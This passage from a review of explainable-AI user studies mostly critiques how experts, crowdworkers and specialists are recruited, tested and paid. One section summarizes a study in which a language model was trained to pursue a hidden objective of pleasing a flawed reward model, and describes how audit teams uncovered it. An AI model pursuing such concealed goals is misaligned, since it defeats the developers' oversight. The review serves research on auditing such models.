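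Careless crowdworkers are an unlikely cause of the larger gap, because random clicking shrinks differences. The larger gap may partly be because the laboratory participants scored near 100% with natural images and had little room to improve. When Zimmermann and colleagues compared odds instead of percentages, which partly corrects for this, the crowdworkers' gap was only 1.35 times as large. The choice of feature maps may also matter. In the second laboratory experiment, which used different feature maps, the mixed group of experts and laypeople scored 91% with natural images and 72% with synthetic ones, also a gap of 19 points. The gap therefore varied as much between two laboratory experiments as between the laboratory and Mechanical Turk.

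Accuracy with synthetic images was 82% and 72% in the two laboratory experiments and 65% online. A team that tested only synthetic images could have reached quite different conclusions about how well people understood them, depending on which of these experiments it ran.

### A harder task for crowdworkers and two experts

The main experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict how hiding part of a photograph would affect the activation of one unit of the network (here, a whole feature map). Participants saw a photograph that strongly activated the unit and two copies of it, each with a square hiding a different part. They had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, the right answer is the copy that still shows the dog's head.

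The analysis included five groups of 50 crowdworkers. One group saw synthetic reference images, one saw natural photographs, and one saw a mixture. Another saw photographs that were blurred except for the most important patch, and the last group saw no references. Everyone completed 18 main trials and three catch trials, which had obvious answers and served as attention checks. Zimmermann and colleagues set five exclusion rules in advance and recruited a replacement when someone broke one. They excluded people who:

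- needed more than five attempts to get a block of practice trials completely right
- answered more than one of the three catch trials wrongly
- chose the same side of the screen in every trial
- spent less than 20 seconds on the instructions (15 in the group without references)
- finished the whole experiment in under 90 seconds (40 in the group without references) or took longer than 900

The group without references scored 60%, the group with synthetic images scored 67%, and the groups with other explanations scored between 66% and 67%. Explanations therefore raised accuracy by about 7 points, whichever images people saw. Some of this accuracy doesn't require any knowledge of the unit, since the rule of always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied part of the photograph scored 63%.

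The exclusion rules also make the 7 points harder to interpret. Crowdworkers with references had to repeat the practice trials, with feedback each time, until they got a block completely right. Those without references did not, because their practice trials had no obvious answers, and they also needed different catch trials. The screening therefore came after random assignment and differed between people with and without references, so it could have left more careful people in some groups than in others. People with references also got more practice and earned about $18 an hour, compared with $12 for those without.

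To see how well an expert could do, the first two authors completed every trial with every type of reference. They scored 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. Zimmermann and colleagues took this small gap, response times of roughly 4 to 9 seconds per trial, and above-chance agreement between workers as evidence that the crowdworkers were trying. The gap by itself is weak evidence, because random clicking by some workers lowers the average only slightly on a task where even good performance is around 70%. If 80% of a group scores 70% and the rest click at random, the group still averages 66%.

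Two authors also cannot represent AI experts in general. They had designed the task and saw the same photographs several times, so their scores are weak evidence of how a machine-learning researcher new to the task would do.

### Journalists and crowdworkers judging the news

Knowing about neural networks was of limited use in the vision tasks. Expertise is more likely to matter when participants judge something they deal with at work. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to rate the truthfulness of eight news items. Participants rated each item alone, then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers simulated the AI's ratings and made two of them wrong, presenting one true story as false and one false story as true.

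Each person used one of three randomly assigned versions of the system. The first showed only the AI's rating. The second added coloured highlights on important or emotional passages and a readability score. The third gave a short written explanation of why the item was true or false.

| Version | Crowdworkers | Journalists | p-value for the accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 134 | 8 | 0.06 |
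| Highlights and readability | 140 | 9 | 0.02 |
| Written explanation | 132 | 10 | 0.32 |

Without the AI, crowdworkers were right 73% of the time and journalists 88%. With it, crowdworkers improved to 82%, while journalists hardly changed, at 89%. These gains come from the AI's support as a whole, including the version without explanations, so they don't measure the effect of the explanations.

Schmitt and colleagues concluded that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to expert performance. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers with highlights, but not with written explanations. But the gap was also not significant in the version without explanations, so by the same reasoning crowdworkers would already match journalists when they saw only a rating. To show that written explanations helped crowdworkers more than journalists, the researchers would have to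 compare the explanations' effects on the two groups directly, rather than test the gap separately in each version.

A direct comparison would have had little chance of detecting a difference, because there were so few journalists. The standard error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. If scores are equally spread in both groups, an average from 27 people has a standard error about 3.9 times as large as one from 406 (√(406/27) ≈ 3.9). The estimated effect of explanations on journalists compares only 10 people who got written explanations with 8 who got none.

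Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, which is about what chance alone produces when people who are right 80% of the time judge eight items each. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two groups' explanation effects only if that difference was at least about 19 points. Journalists who are already right 88% of the time can't improve by more than 12 points. Recruiting more crowdworkers would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would reduce the detectable difference by less than a point.

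The groups also differed in overreliance. Both agreed with the AI less often on the two items it got wrong, but journalists agreed much less than crowdworkers did. Journalists check facts for a living, so it makes sense that they would notice a wrong rating more easily, but two items are little evidence for a general claim.

Expertise may not always protect people from misleading explanations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes a bird-identification study by Morrison and colleagues in which domain experts were more susceptible to one kind, where the AI had named the wrong species and the explanation showed example photographs that fitted its answer. Experts may know enough to see the resemblance and find it convincing.

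The journalists also reported less trust in the AI than the crowdworkers did when it gave only a rating (p = 0.03) and when it gave highlights (p = 0.04), but not significantly less when it gave written explanations. Again, these are separate comparisons and don't show that the explanations changed trust more in one group than in the other.

### Doctors inside and outside their speciality

Medical studies can compare people who are all highly trained but know different amounts about the task. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, reported a benefit for doctors who were not specialists in the task. This fits the idea that a radiologist has less to gain from an explanation of an X-ray than a doctor who is less skilled at reading X-rays. As in the news study, however, a benefit for one group does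 not by itself show that the other benefits less. The finding is also about correct advice, so it does not show whether the explanations increased overreliance when the AI was wrong.

Specialists do not always gain less. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 10 lung-cancer specialists and 10 other doctors, including residents and general oncologists, each assessed 10 real patients. They predicted whether each patient's disease would be controlled, first alone and then with a statistical model's prediction and an explanation of it. The explanation used SHAP, which calculates how much each piece of information contributed to the model's output.

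Sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the doctors identified, rose from 68% to 83% among specialists and from 77% to 90% among the other doctors. Both improvements were significant and similar in size (15 and 13 points), but with only 10 doctors in each group, this is weak evidence that the two kinds of doctor benefit equally. It is surprising that the specialists had lower sensitivity both before and after they saw the model. This may mean that they were more cautious about giving a positive answer, since sensitivity rises when doctors say "yes" more often. Overall accuracy is a better guide here, and it rose less, from 57% to 65% across all 20 doctors.

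These numbers also don't measure the effect of the explanation. The doctors received the model's prediction and the explanation together, on their second look at each patient, so the improvement could have come from the prediction, the explanation or the second look. A third group that received the prediction without the explanation would have separated the explanation's effect from the other two.

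### The same people with familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Doctors, journalists and crowdworkers differ in many ways besides knowledge. To avoid this problem, researchers can test the same people on both familiar and unfamiliar material. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, recruited 96 native English speakers through Prolific and showed them handwritten numerals that a neural network had labelled. Half were familiar numerals, such as 3 and 5, and half were in Kannada, an Indian script the participants were unlikely to know. For each numeral, participants saw the network's label and, as an explanation, three similar examples from its training data, then rated whether the label was correct. They could refer to a standard version of each numeral at the start of each half.

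Participants recognised the network's correct answers nearly every time for familiar numerals and 90% of the time for Kannada. They spotted 77% of its errors in familiar numerals but only 43% in Kannada. Ford and Keane tested the difference between the two scripts, and it was highly significant for ratings of correctness. Because the same people judged both scripts, differences in motivation or general ability can't explain this result. The Kannada numerals could have been harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity, but Ford and Keane matched the images for visual similarity to reduce this risk.

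This is good evidence that knowing the subject helps people notice an AI's mistakes, but it doesn't show whether explanations help experts more than novices, because everyone saw explanations for every numeral. Ford and Keane concluded that the examples did not improve people's ability to find errors in the unfamiliar script, but to know this they would have needed a group that judged the Kannada numerals without examples. They describe an earlier experiment on familiar numerals that did have such a group, in which explanations made people rate the network's errors as less incorrect. It would be useful to know whether explanations have the same effect, perhaps more strongly, when people can't read the script.

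Participants' opinions did not closely match their performance. They rated the explanations of the network's errors at 3.71 out of 5 for Kannada and 3.49 for familiar numerals, although they missed far more of the Kannada errors. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the scripts. By contrast, Ford and Keane cite a study by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations increased domain experts' trust in a decision-support system but not that of non-experts.

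### What AI students and other people prefer

Participants can also differ in how much they know about AI, regardless of the study's subject. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 Mechanical Turk workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The researchers screened both groups, which had similar levels of education. All participants were 25 or younger and received $10.

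Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded astronauts. The robots moved identically and differed only in what they displayed about their actions. One gave reasons in ordinary language. Another only stated each action, such as "I will move right". The third displayed unlabeled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how good each available action was. Participants weren't told what the numbers meant or which action each number belonged to. Participants then ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each robot, and their willingness to give it a second chance after a failure.

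Both groups tended to prefer the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed about the other two. The AI students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about 2.2 times the crowdworkers', while the crowdworkers' odds of ranking the robot that stated its actions higher were about twice the students'. Ehsan and colleagues tested the interaction between group and type of explanation, so this is one of the few comparisons to show directly that two groups responded differently to the same explanations.

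This difference is only one of opinion, though, because nobody had to predict a robot's next move or decide whether to rely on it. In the rankings for understandability, the AI students' odds of ranking the numbers higher were nearly nine times the crowdworkers', even though the numbers had no labels. The students had just studied the kind of algorithm that controlled the robots, and may have felt that they understood the numbers or could work them out. From ratings alone, researchers might have concluded that raw numbers are a good explanation for AI experts.

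The size of the crowdworker group is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), reported 53 crowdworkers instead of 83 but the same odds ratios and p-values, so one of the two counts is probably a mistake. The difference would not change the main conclusion much, but it affects how precisely the study could estimate the crowdworkers' preferences.

### Samples that mix several kinds of participants

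Some researchers recruit different kinds of people and analyse their data together. The study by Casolin and colleagues had 274 participants: 95 Mechanical Turk workers, 46 volunteers recruited in person at a university, and 133 psychology students who had to take part in research for their course. The crowdworkers received $1.20 plus 5 cents for each correct final answer. The university participants received a coffee voucher or course credit regardless of how well they did.

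All participants identified birds in 12 photographs, answering once before and once after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was right about 7 of the 12 birds. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw highlighted features, similar example photographs, or both. The explanations did not improve final accuracy, which was 66.9% without them and between 63.4% and 65.5% with them. Examples seemed to increase overreliance. When people had started with the right answer and the AI suggested a wrong one, those without explanations kept their own answer 89% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw examples and 73% for those who saw both examples and highlights.

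Casolin and colleagues assigned everyone to an explanation at random, so mixing the three sources does not bias these comparisons. But they reported only averages over all three sources, and about half of the participants were psychology students. If examples misled students but not crowdworkers, or the reverse, the average would hide it. Readers therefore can't tell whether recruitment or payment made a difference.

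They divided participants by ability, according to whether their first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's. Differences in reliance between explanation styles were statistically detectable only among the high-ability participants, and only weakly. Here too, they did not directly test whether the effect differed between the groups. The explanations could also have influenced which group participants fell into, because participants gave each first answer after seeing the AI's advice on earlier birds and may have learned from it.

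Comparing the three sources would have been difficult with this sample. An even split across the four conditions gives about 24 crowdworkers, 12 volunteers and 33 students in each, enough to detect only very large differences. Publishing the separate averages would still take almost no effort, and other researchers could combine them with results from similar studies in a meta-analysis. This is probably the only realistic way to get precise estimates for groups that are hard to recruit. If six studies of the same size and design as the one with journalists each reported the explanation effect for both groups, together they could detect a difference of about 8 points instead of 19.

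A meta-analysis can also compare studies of crowdworkers with separate studies of experts, which are easier to find than studies that test both groups. But the two kinds of study usually set different tasks. Crowdworkers tend to judge everyday photographs, while doctors judge scans, so a difference between their average explanation effects could come from the people or from the images. Comparing the groups within a single study avoids this problem because both see the same material.

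## Studies of specialists doing their own work

Comparisons between experts and laypeople usually give both groups a task built for the experiment. In application-grounded studies, specialists do their own work, so researchers don't have to assume that a crowdworker can stand in for a fraud analyst. But specialists are few and busy, so researchers often recruit fewer than a dozen. The choice of participants also doesn't determine the result by itself, since two studies of fraud detection reached different conclusions with the same three people.

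### Three fraud analysts at an online retailer

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations in an online retailer's fraud-prevention system. The retailer's model gives every purchase a risk score. The system automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones, and human analysts decide the rest, which are hard cases because the model is least certain about them.

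Three professional analysts who already used the system took part. For the first set of purchases, they saw only the details, such as the shipping address and the time since the customer's last order. For the next set they also saw the model's score, and for the last set they saw the score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that had most affected the score, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. Some of these lists came from SHAP. Others came from LIME, which approximates the model around a single case with a much simpler model, or from TreeInterpreter, which adds up each feature's contribution along the branches of the model's decision trees.

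The analysts were right about 62% of purchases when they saw only the details, 51% when they also saw the score, and between 57% and 60% when they saw an explanation too. Jesus and colleagues concluded that all three kinds of explanation improved accuracy over the score alone, but none of these improvements was statistically significant, even at their lenient threshold of 0.10. They had planned the sample to detect differences of 15 percentage points, and the improvements were between 5 and 9. The analysts were most accurate with neither a score nor an explanation, although they took longer (59.5 seconds per purchase, against 44.6 with the score).

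The researchers balanced the sample so that half of the purchases were fraudulent. Guessing would therefore have an expected accuracy of 50%, so the analysts did hardly better than chance when they saw the score.

### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, went back to the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods. They thought that the earlier experiment differed too much from the analysts' real work, and changed several things:

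- The fraud rate was 15%, as it really is among the purchases that analysts review.
- Analysts could escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague instead of having to approve or reject it.
- Each condition had 500 purchases, up from 200 or 300.
- Two new conditions served as placebos. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the number of cents in the price.
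- The main measure of correct decisions was money lost, not accuracy.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Seconds per purchase, 15% fraud | Money lost, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
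| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

(TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, and both studies used it.)

The score significantly raised accuracy this time, by almost 6 points, after lowering it by 11 in the earlier experiment. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce the money lost compared with the score alone, and the explanations did no better than random features. Analysts also took longer to decide with explanations, averaging 67.3 seconds with TreeSHAP and 51.3 with the score alone. The delays with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter were significant, but the smaller delay with LIME was not.

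These times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated purchase, to allow for the senior colleague's work. Analysts escalated 2.2% of purchases with the score alone and 3.2% with TreeSHAP, which accounts for about 6 of the 16 extra seconds. They probably spent the other 10 seconds or so reading and checking the explanation. By the same arithmetic, the score saved time mostly by reducing escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%.

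The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with explanations, giving their decisions the highest confidence rating 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone. They also rated the information as much poorer when the explanations were random or irrelevant, so they could tell sensible explanations from senseless ones, but this didn't lead them to better decisions.

Recruiting experts wasn't enough to settle whether explanations help, since the participants were the same. The fraud rate plausibly explains part of the difference. Given only the purchase details, the analysts rejected roughly 26% of purchases when half were fraudulent (a figure calculated from their error rates) and 22% when 15% were. Their rejection rate hardly changed, although fraud was more than three times as common in one sample as in the other. This fits Hullman and colleagues' concern that the expectations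 experts bring from work may not match the researchers' data.

Amarasinghe and colleagues made all of the changes at once, so it's impossible to say how much each one mattered. The new measure can't fully explain the different results, because the score's effect on accuracy also changed direction. Chance may also have contributed, since the drop in accuracy that Jesus and colleagues found had a p-value of 0.08, which is fairly weak evidence. Amarasinghe and colleagues also describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but it was not, so the two sets of results on explanations conflict less than their summaries suggest.

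### Counting money instead of mistakes

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. Approving every purchase in the second experiment would have been 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition, but it would have caught no fraud.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would cost, which they call percent dollar regret. They assumed that a legitimate purchase is worth its price now and three times its price in later business from the same customer. If an analyst blocks it, the customer may pay another way, so the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times the price, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. The measure is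 then:

money lost = (0.8 × value of legitimate purchases blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

For example, suppose two analysts each review ten $100 purchases, two of which are fraudulent, and each analyst judges eight correctly. The eight legitimate purchases could bring in $3,200. One analyst catches both frauds but blocks two legitimate customers, which costs $160, or 5% of that. The other approves everything, which costs $600, or about 19%.

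The score raised accuracy without saving a significant amount of money because it mostly stopped analysts from blocking legitimate customers, which costs less than missing a fraud. The share of frauds they caught stayed at about 49%. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest loss of any condition, though neither differed significantly from the score alone.

The weights are partly guesswork. Amarasinghe and colleagues chose them after the experiment, using past transactions and conversations with the analysts. They also tried other values, such as a cost of one to six times the price for a missed fraud, and found no significant difference between conditions with any combination. But the analysts could not have aimed for weights that were chosen after they had finished. The analysts said they tried to be both fast and correct, and that at work their managers tell them which matters more,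 depending on the client and the time of year. Even experts doing their own job may therefore need a stated scoring rule before researchers can judge their decisions.

### What three analysts can show

There were too few analysts to split into groups with and without explanations, so the researchers randomly assigned purchases to conditions and had every analyst work in every condition. Random assignment makes the sets of purchases similar on average, but it doesn't control for the order of the conditions, which was the same for everyone: details only, then the score, then the explanations.

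Practice could explain some of the speed-up when the score was added, because the analysts had already reviewed 500 purchases by then. It can't easily explain why they slowed down again when explanations were added, so the finding that explanations increased review time is more secure, although tiredness or an unfamiliar screen could have contributed to the slowdown. TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw, and the placebos came last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by the time they saw the placebos. Giving each analyst the conditions in a different order would have helped, even with only three people.

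The number of purchases determines how precisely the experiment measures these three analysts. By Lehr's rule, 500 purchases per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of 2 or 3 points. For conclusions about other analysts, however, the sample size is three, regardless of how many purchases each one reviews. If the slowdown from TreeSHAP varied between analysts with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the 95% confidence interval for the average slowdown among analysts in general would extend about 25 seconds on either side of the observed average (4.30 × 10/√3), which is more than the slowdown itself.

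The three analysts used the explanations differently. One told the researchers that they stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, while another read and double-checked them. But the three were the partner organisation's entire staff of analysts for this kind of fraud, so in deciding whether to add these explanations to its screens, the organisation would have results from everyone who would use them.

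### Simplified tasks and real ones

Forward simulation is a much larger simplification than a balanced sample or a missing escalation button, because it replaces the decision with a different task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results on such a task carry over to real decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, the study found that how well people predicted the AI's output with the help of explanations did not predict how well those explanations helped them with a real decision. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict it either.

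Fraud analysts already have the model's score on their screen, so they never need to guess it. They need to know whether the purchase is fraudulent, and an explanation can make the score perfectly predictable without revealing whether it is right. Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt that people need to be able to predict a model to use it well, whereas Baer and colleagues treat that ability as a minimum requirement. The answer probably depends on the job. Someone who checks a model before its release has to anticipate what it will do on new cases, while an analyst who sees each score has less need to.

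Studies that use real tasks can also mislead if they lack a comparison. Lundberg and colleagues (2018) asked five anaesthesiologists to detect the risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations, with and without an AI system that explained its predictions. They did better with the system, but Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that nobody saw the predictions without explanations. The lung-cancer study lacked the same comparison.

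### Eight sleep scorers

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied sleep scorers, specialists who read overnight recordings of sleeping patients and mark arousals. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep visible in the patient's brain waves, and doctors use the number per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

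Eight professional scorers with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics marked arousals with the help of an AI model. In some conditions, the model only suggested where an arousal began. In others, it also displayed its confidence, its threshold for reporting an arousal, and the signals that most influenced its suggestions. Scorers saw the suggestions either from the start or afterwards, as a check on their own work. Each scorer scored about three hours of sleep in each of the four conditions, in random order.

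The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. It is high only if a scorer finds most of the true arousals and marks few false ones.

| Condition | Scorer with AI | AI alone | Scorer with AI, relative to AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a later check, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| AI as a later check, without explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| AI from the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
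| AI from the start, without explanations | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved relative performance by about 18% on average, and by 30% when the AI served as a later check. Both results were significant. However, each condition used one patient's recording for all eight scorers, so the effect of the explanations can't be separated from the difficulty of the recording. The AI did worse on both recordings that came with explanations. Relative performance is meant to correct for this by dividing the scorers' results by the AI's score, but the division also produces most of the gain. Before dividing, scorers averaged 0.565 with explanations and 0.55 without. Rotating the recordings between conditions would have solved the problem without requiring more participants.

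Disagreement among the experts also made the results hard to interpret. The hospital's records contained one expert's marks for each patient, and the AI had learned from marks of this kind. Measured against the hospital's marks, the scorers improved from 0.42 alone to 0.56 with the AI. But when the researchers built a consensus from all the unaided scorers and the hospital's expert, the average was 0.57 both with and without the AI. The scorers may therefore have learned the hospital's style of marking from the AI without becoming more correct. Agreement between the scorers was only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it's hard to say what "correct" means for this task.

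A single unusual participant also affects the results more in a group of eight. One scorer marked 212 arousals on two recordings when working unaided, while the others marked between 48 and 124. In one condition, this scorer looked only at the parts of the night that the AI had highlighted. The scorer was a professional and seems to have trusted the AI a great deal, though the same behavior in a crowdworker might look careless.

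### Experts who decline

Each scorer received €300, but many of the experts whom Kraft and colleagues approached declined, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or that their expert knowledge would become public. Both fears are reasonable, since scorers who help improve such a system may make their own jobs unnecessary. A larger payment might persuade some of them, but it wouldn't address these fears.

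Most of the eight who remained wanted to improve sleep diagnostics or were interested in AI and technology. Seven of the eight (88%) said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none. If another 12 experts had declined to take part, the share of all 20 who would adopt it could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the 12 would, to 95%, if all of them would. The 88% is therefore a poor estimate of how sleep scorers in general would respond, especially because people who fear the technology are probably less willing to adopt it.

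Refusals bias comparisons between conditions less, because the same people worked in all of them. The result still applies only to the kind of person who agrees to take part. Sceptics may check the AI's suggestions more carefully, in which case a sample without them would overstate overreliance. The most skilled scorers may also have the most knowledge to protect, and an explanation might have helped them less. Researchers could learn something about the people who decline by counting them and asking them one or two questions, such as how long they have done the job. This problem hardly arose in the fraud experiments, since every analyst on the staff took part.

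### Data scientists and their own tools

Many interpretability tools are made for data scientists, who use them to find faults in a model before anyone relies on it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists find these faults. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems at work, then built these problems into a data set on people's incomes. For instance, they changed the age of some high earners to 38, as if somebody had filled in missing ages with the average. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged exactly 38.

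Eleven data scientists from a large technology company explored a dataset and a model trained on it. Six used a generalised additive model, which is simple enough to display the effect of each feature as a curve, and five used SHAP on a more complex model. On average, they noticed 2.5 of six problems. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, but only four questioned a spike at age 38, and one noticed that the same employer appeared under three names. One participant said of the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participants were still fairly confident that they understood the charts (5.6 out of 7).

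Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw false explanations that showed the least important features as the most important and vice versa. These participants had less confidence in the model but were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions or to rate it as unready for use. Very few people in either group fully understood the charts. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% could accurately say what the scores on the axis meant.

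People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model. These relationships come from exploratory analyses, and some are weak. For example, experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how reasonable people found the explanations (a correlation of −0.17). Nobody in either part of the research worked without a tool, so the results don't show whether the tools helped or hindered. Still, the research shows that choosing AI experts as participants doesn't guarantee that they understand an explanation, even one made for their profession.

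*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. Both groups used SHAP to explore a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Novices were right 80.9% of the time and experts 74.2%. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 in the novices', so there is little reason to think that novices are better.

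The researchers' observations of how people worked are more informative. Novices studied every chart closely and tended to treat SHAP's output as true. Experts skimmed the charts, wrote their own code to check them and relied more on their own judgement. Several experts also blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model. The test may have favoured the novices' approach, because close reading helps with questions about what a chart contains, but it might be a disadvantage when the explanation is wrong. The two groups were also quite similar. Their average age was 25 and most participants had graduate degrees, so the study was closer to comparing early-career data scientists with each other than comparing beginners with veterans.

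Naqvi and colleagues had difficulty finding these 23 people. They first advertised on Reddit and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on an established test of AI knowledge. In interviews, they found that most of these people knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The team discarded them and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts. Of 290 new respondents, 108 qualified and 23 completed the study, for $40 each. Asking people to rate their own knowledge had not helped, because almost everyone in the first round rated themselves highly. Talking to candidates about their work was slower but revealed who lacked expertise. However, people recruited through the same network may have learned the same habits.

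### Research teams searching for a hidden objective

Some interpretability tools are meant for finding out whether a language model is pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend, a job few people have done. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a test of this job in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to behave in whatever way it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a second model that grades answers during training, and it can have flaws that make it favour bad answers. Four teams of researchers then investigated the trained model without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it.

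Three teams had access to the model's internal numbers and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke the model into revealing its objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to name.

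Three successes are enough to show that skilled researchers can uncover an objective like this one, but it is much harder to know whether interpretability tools made the difference. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as bad luck or less experience, it had a one in four chance of being the team with the least access. The successful teams also had the training data, which may have been enough without interpretability tools.

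A fairer test would give every team the training data and assign the interpretability tools at random. By Lehr's rule, if the tools raised the chance of success from 50% to 75%, the experiment would need about 60 teams with them and 60 without. That many qualified teams may not be available. Researchers could instead have each team audit several models, some with the tools and some without, much as the fraud analysts reviewed purchases in every condition. They could also record how long each team takes, which is more informative than recording only whether it succeeds. Both changes would reduce the number of teams needed, though training several models with different hidden objectives would take a lot of work.

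## Experiments that vary pay and stakes

Fraud analysts and sleep scorers have their own reasons to get a decision right, but a crowdworker loses nothing by misjudging a made-up loan, so researchers often use money to give participants a reason to care. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies from before the end of November 2023 in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI's help. Of these studies, 83 reported base pay, 52 reported a bonus, and 8 did not mention payment.

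In 36 of the studies, researchers used or varied pay for a stated purpose, usually to make the experiment more like real life. They discussed how payment might have affected the results in only 12 of these, and in only 5 did they discuss how they had explained the payment to participants. Most therefore assumed that their payments had worked as intended.

### What each kind of payment rewards

Suppose a study has 20 cases with two possible answers each, and the AI is right on 16 of them. One participant clicks at random for two minutes and gets 10 right. Another accepts every AI answer, which takes five minutes, and gets 16 right. A third checks each answer against the explanation, which takes fifteen minutes, and gets 18 right. On top of the same base pay, they would earn these bonuses:

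| Payment | Clicks at random | Accepts every AI answer | Checks every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay, no bonus | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 cents per correct answer | $1.00 | $1.60 | $1.80 |
| $2 for at least 17 correct answers | $0 | $0 | $2.00 |
| 10 cents per correct answer, minus 10 cents per wrong one | $0 | $1.20 | $1.60 |

Flat pay gives participants no financial reason to check anything, although some will do so out of interest or conscience. At ten cents per correct answer, a participant who spends ten extra minutes checking and gets two more answers right earns only 20 cents more than one who accepts everything, or $1.20 an hour for the extra work. The total bonus on offer is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a study rewards careful work.

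A well-placed threshold can reward care much more strongly. Only the person who checks collects the $2 with a threshold of 17, but with a threshold of 15 the person who accepts everything collects it too, so checking earns nothing extra. In one study that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, participants got $5, five times their base pay, for accuracy above 65%. If the AI in such a study is right more than 65% of the time, the easiest way to earn the bonus is to agree with it.

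Penalties matter most when participants can say that they don't know. If a right answer earns G, a wrong one loses L and "don't know" earns nothing, answering pays on average only when the chance of being right is above L/(G + L). This threshold is 50% when G and L are equal, and 29% with the gain of 5 cents and loss of 2 cents that another study used. Without a penalty the threshold is zero, so participants should always guess.

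In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of explanations from models that answer questions about pictures, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they said they were unsure. The bonus could not fall below zero, which protected the $2 base pay but let anyone with no bonus guess without risking money. Before answering, participants also had to wait for the time an average reader needs to read the explanation, plus ten seconds. This stops people from clicking straight through but doesn't ensure that they read the explanation.

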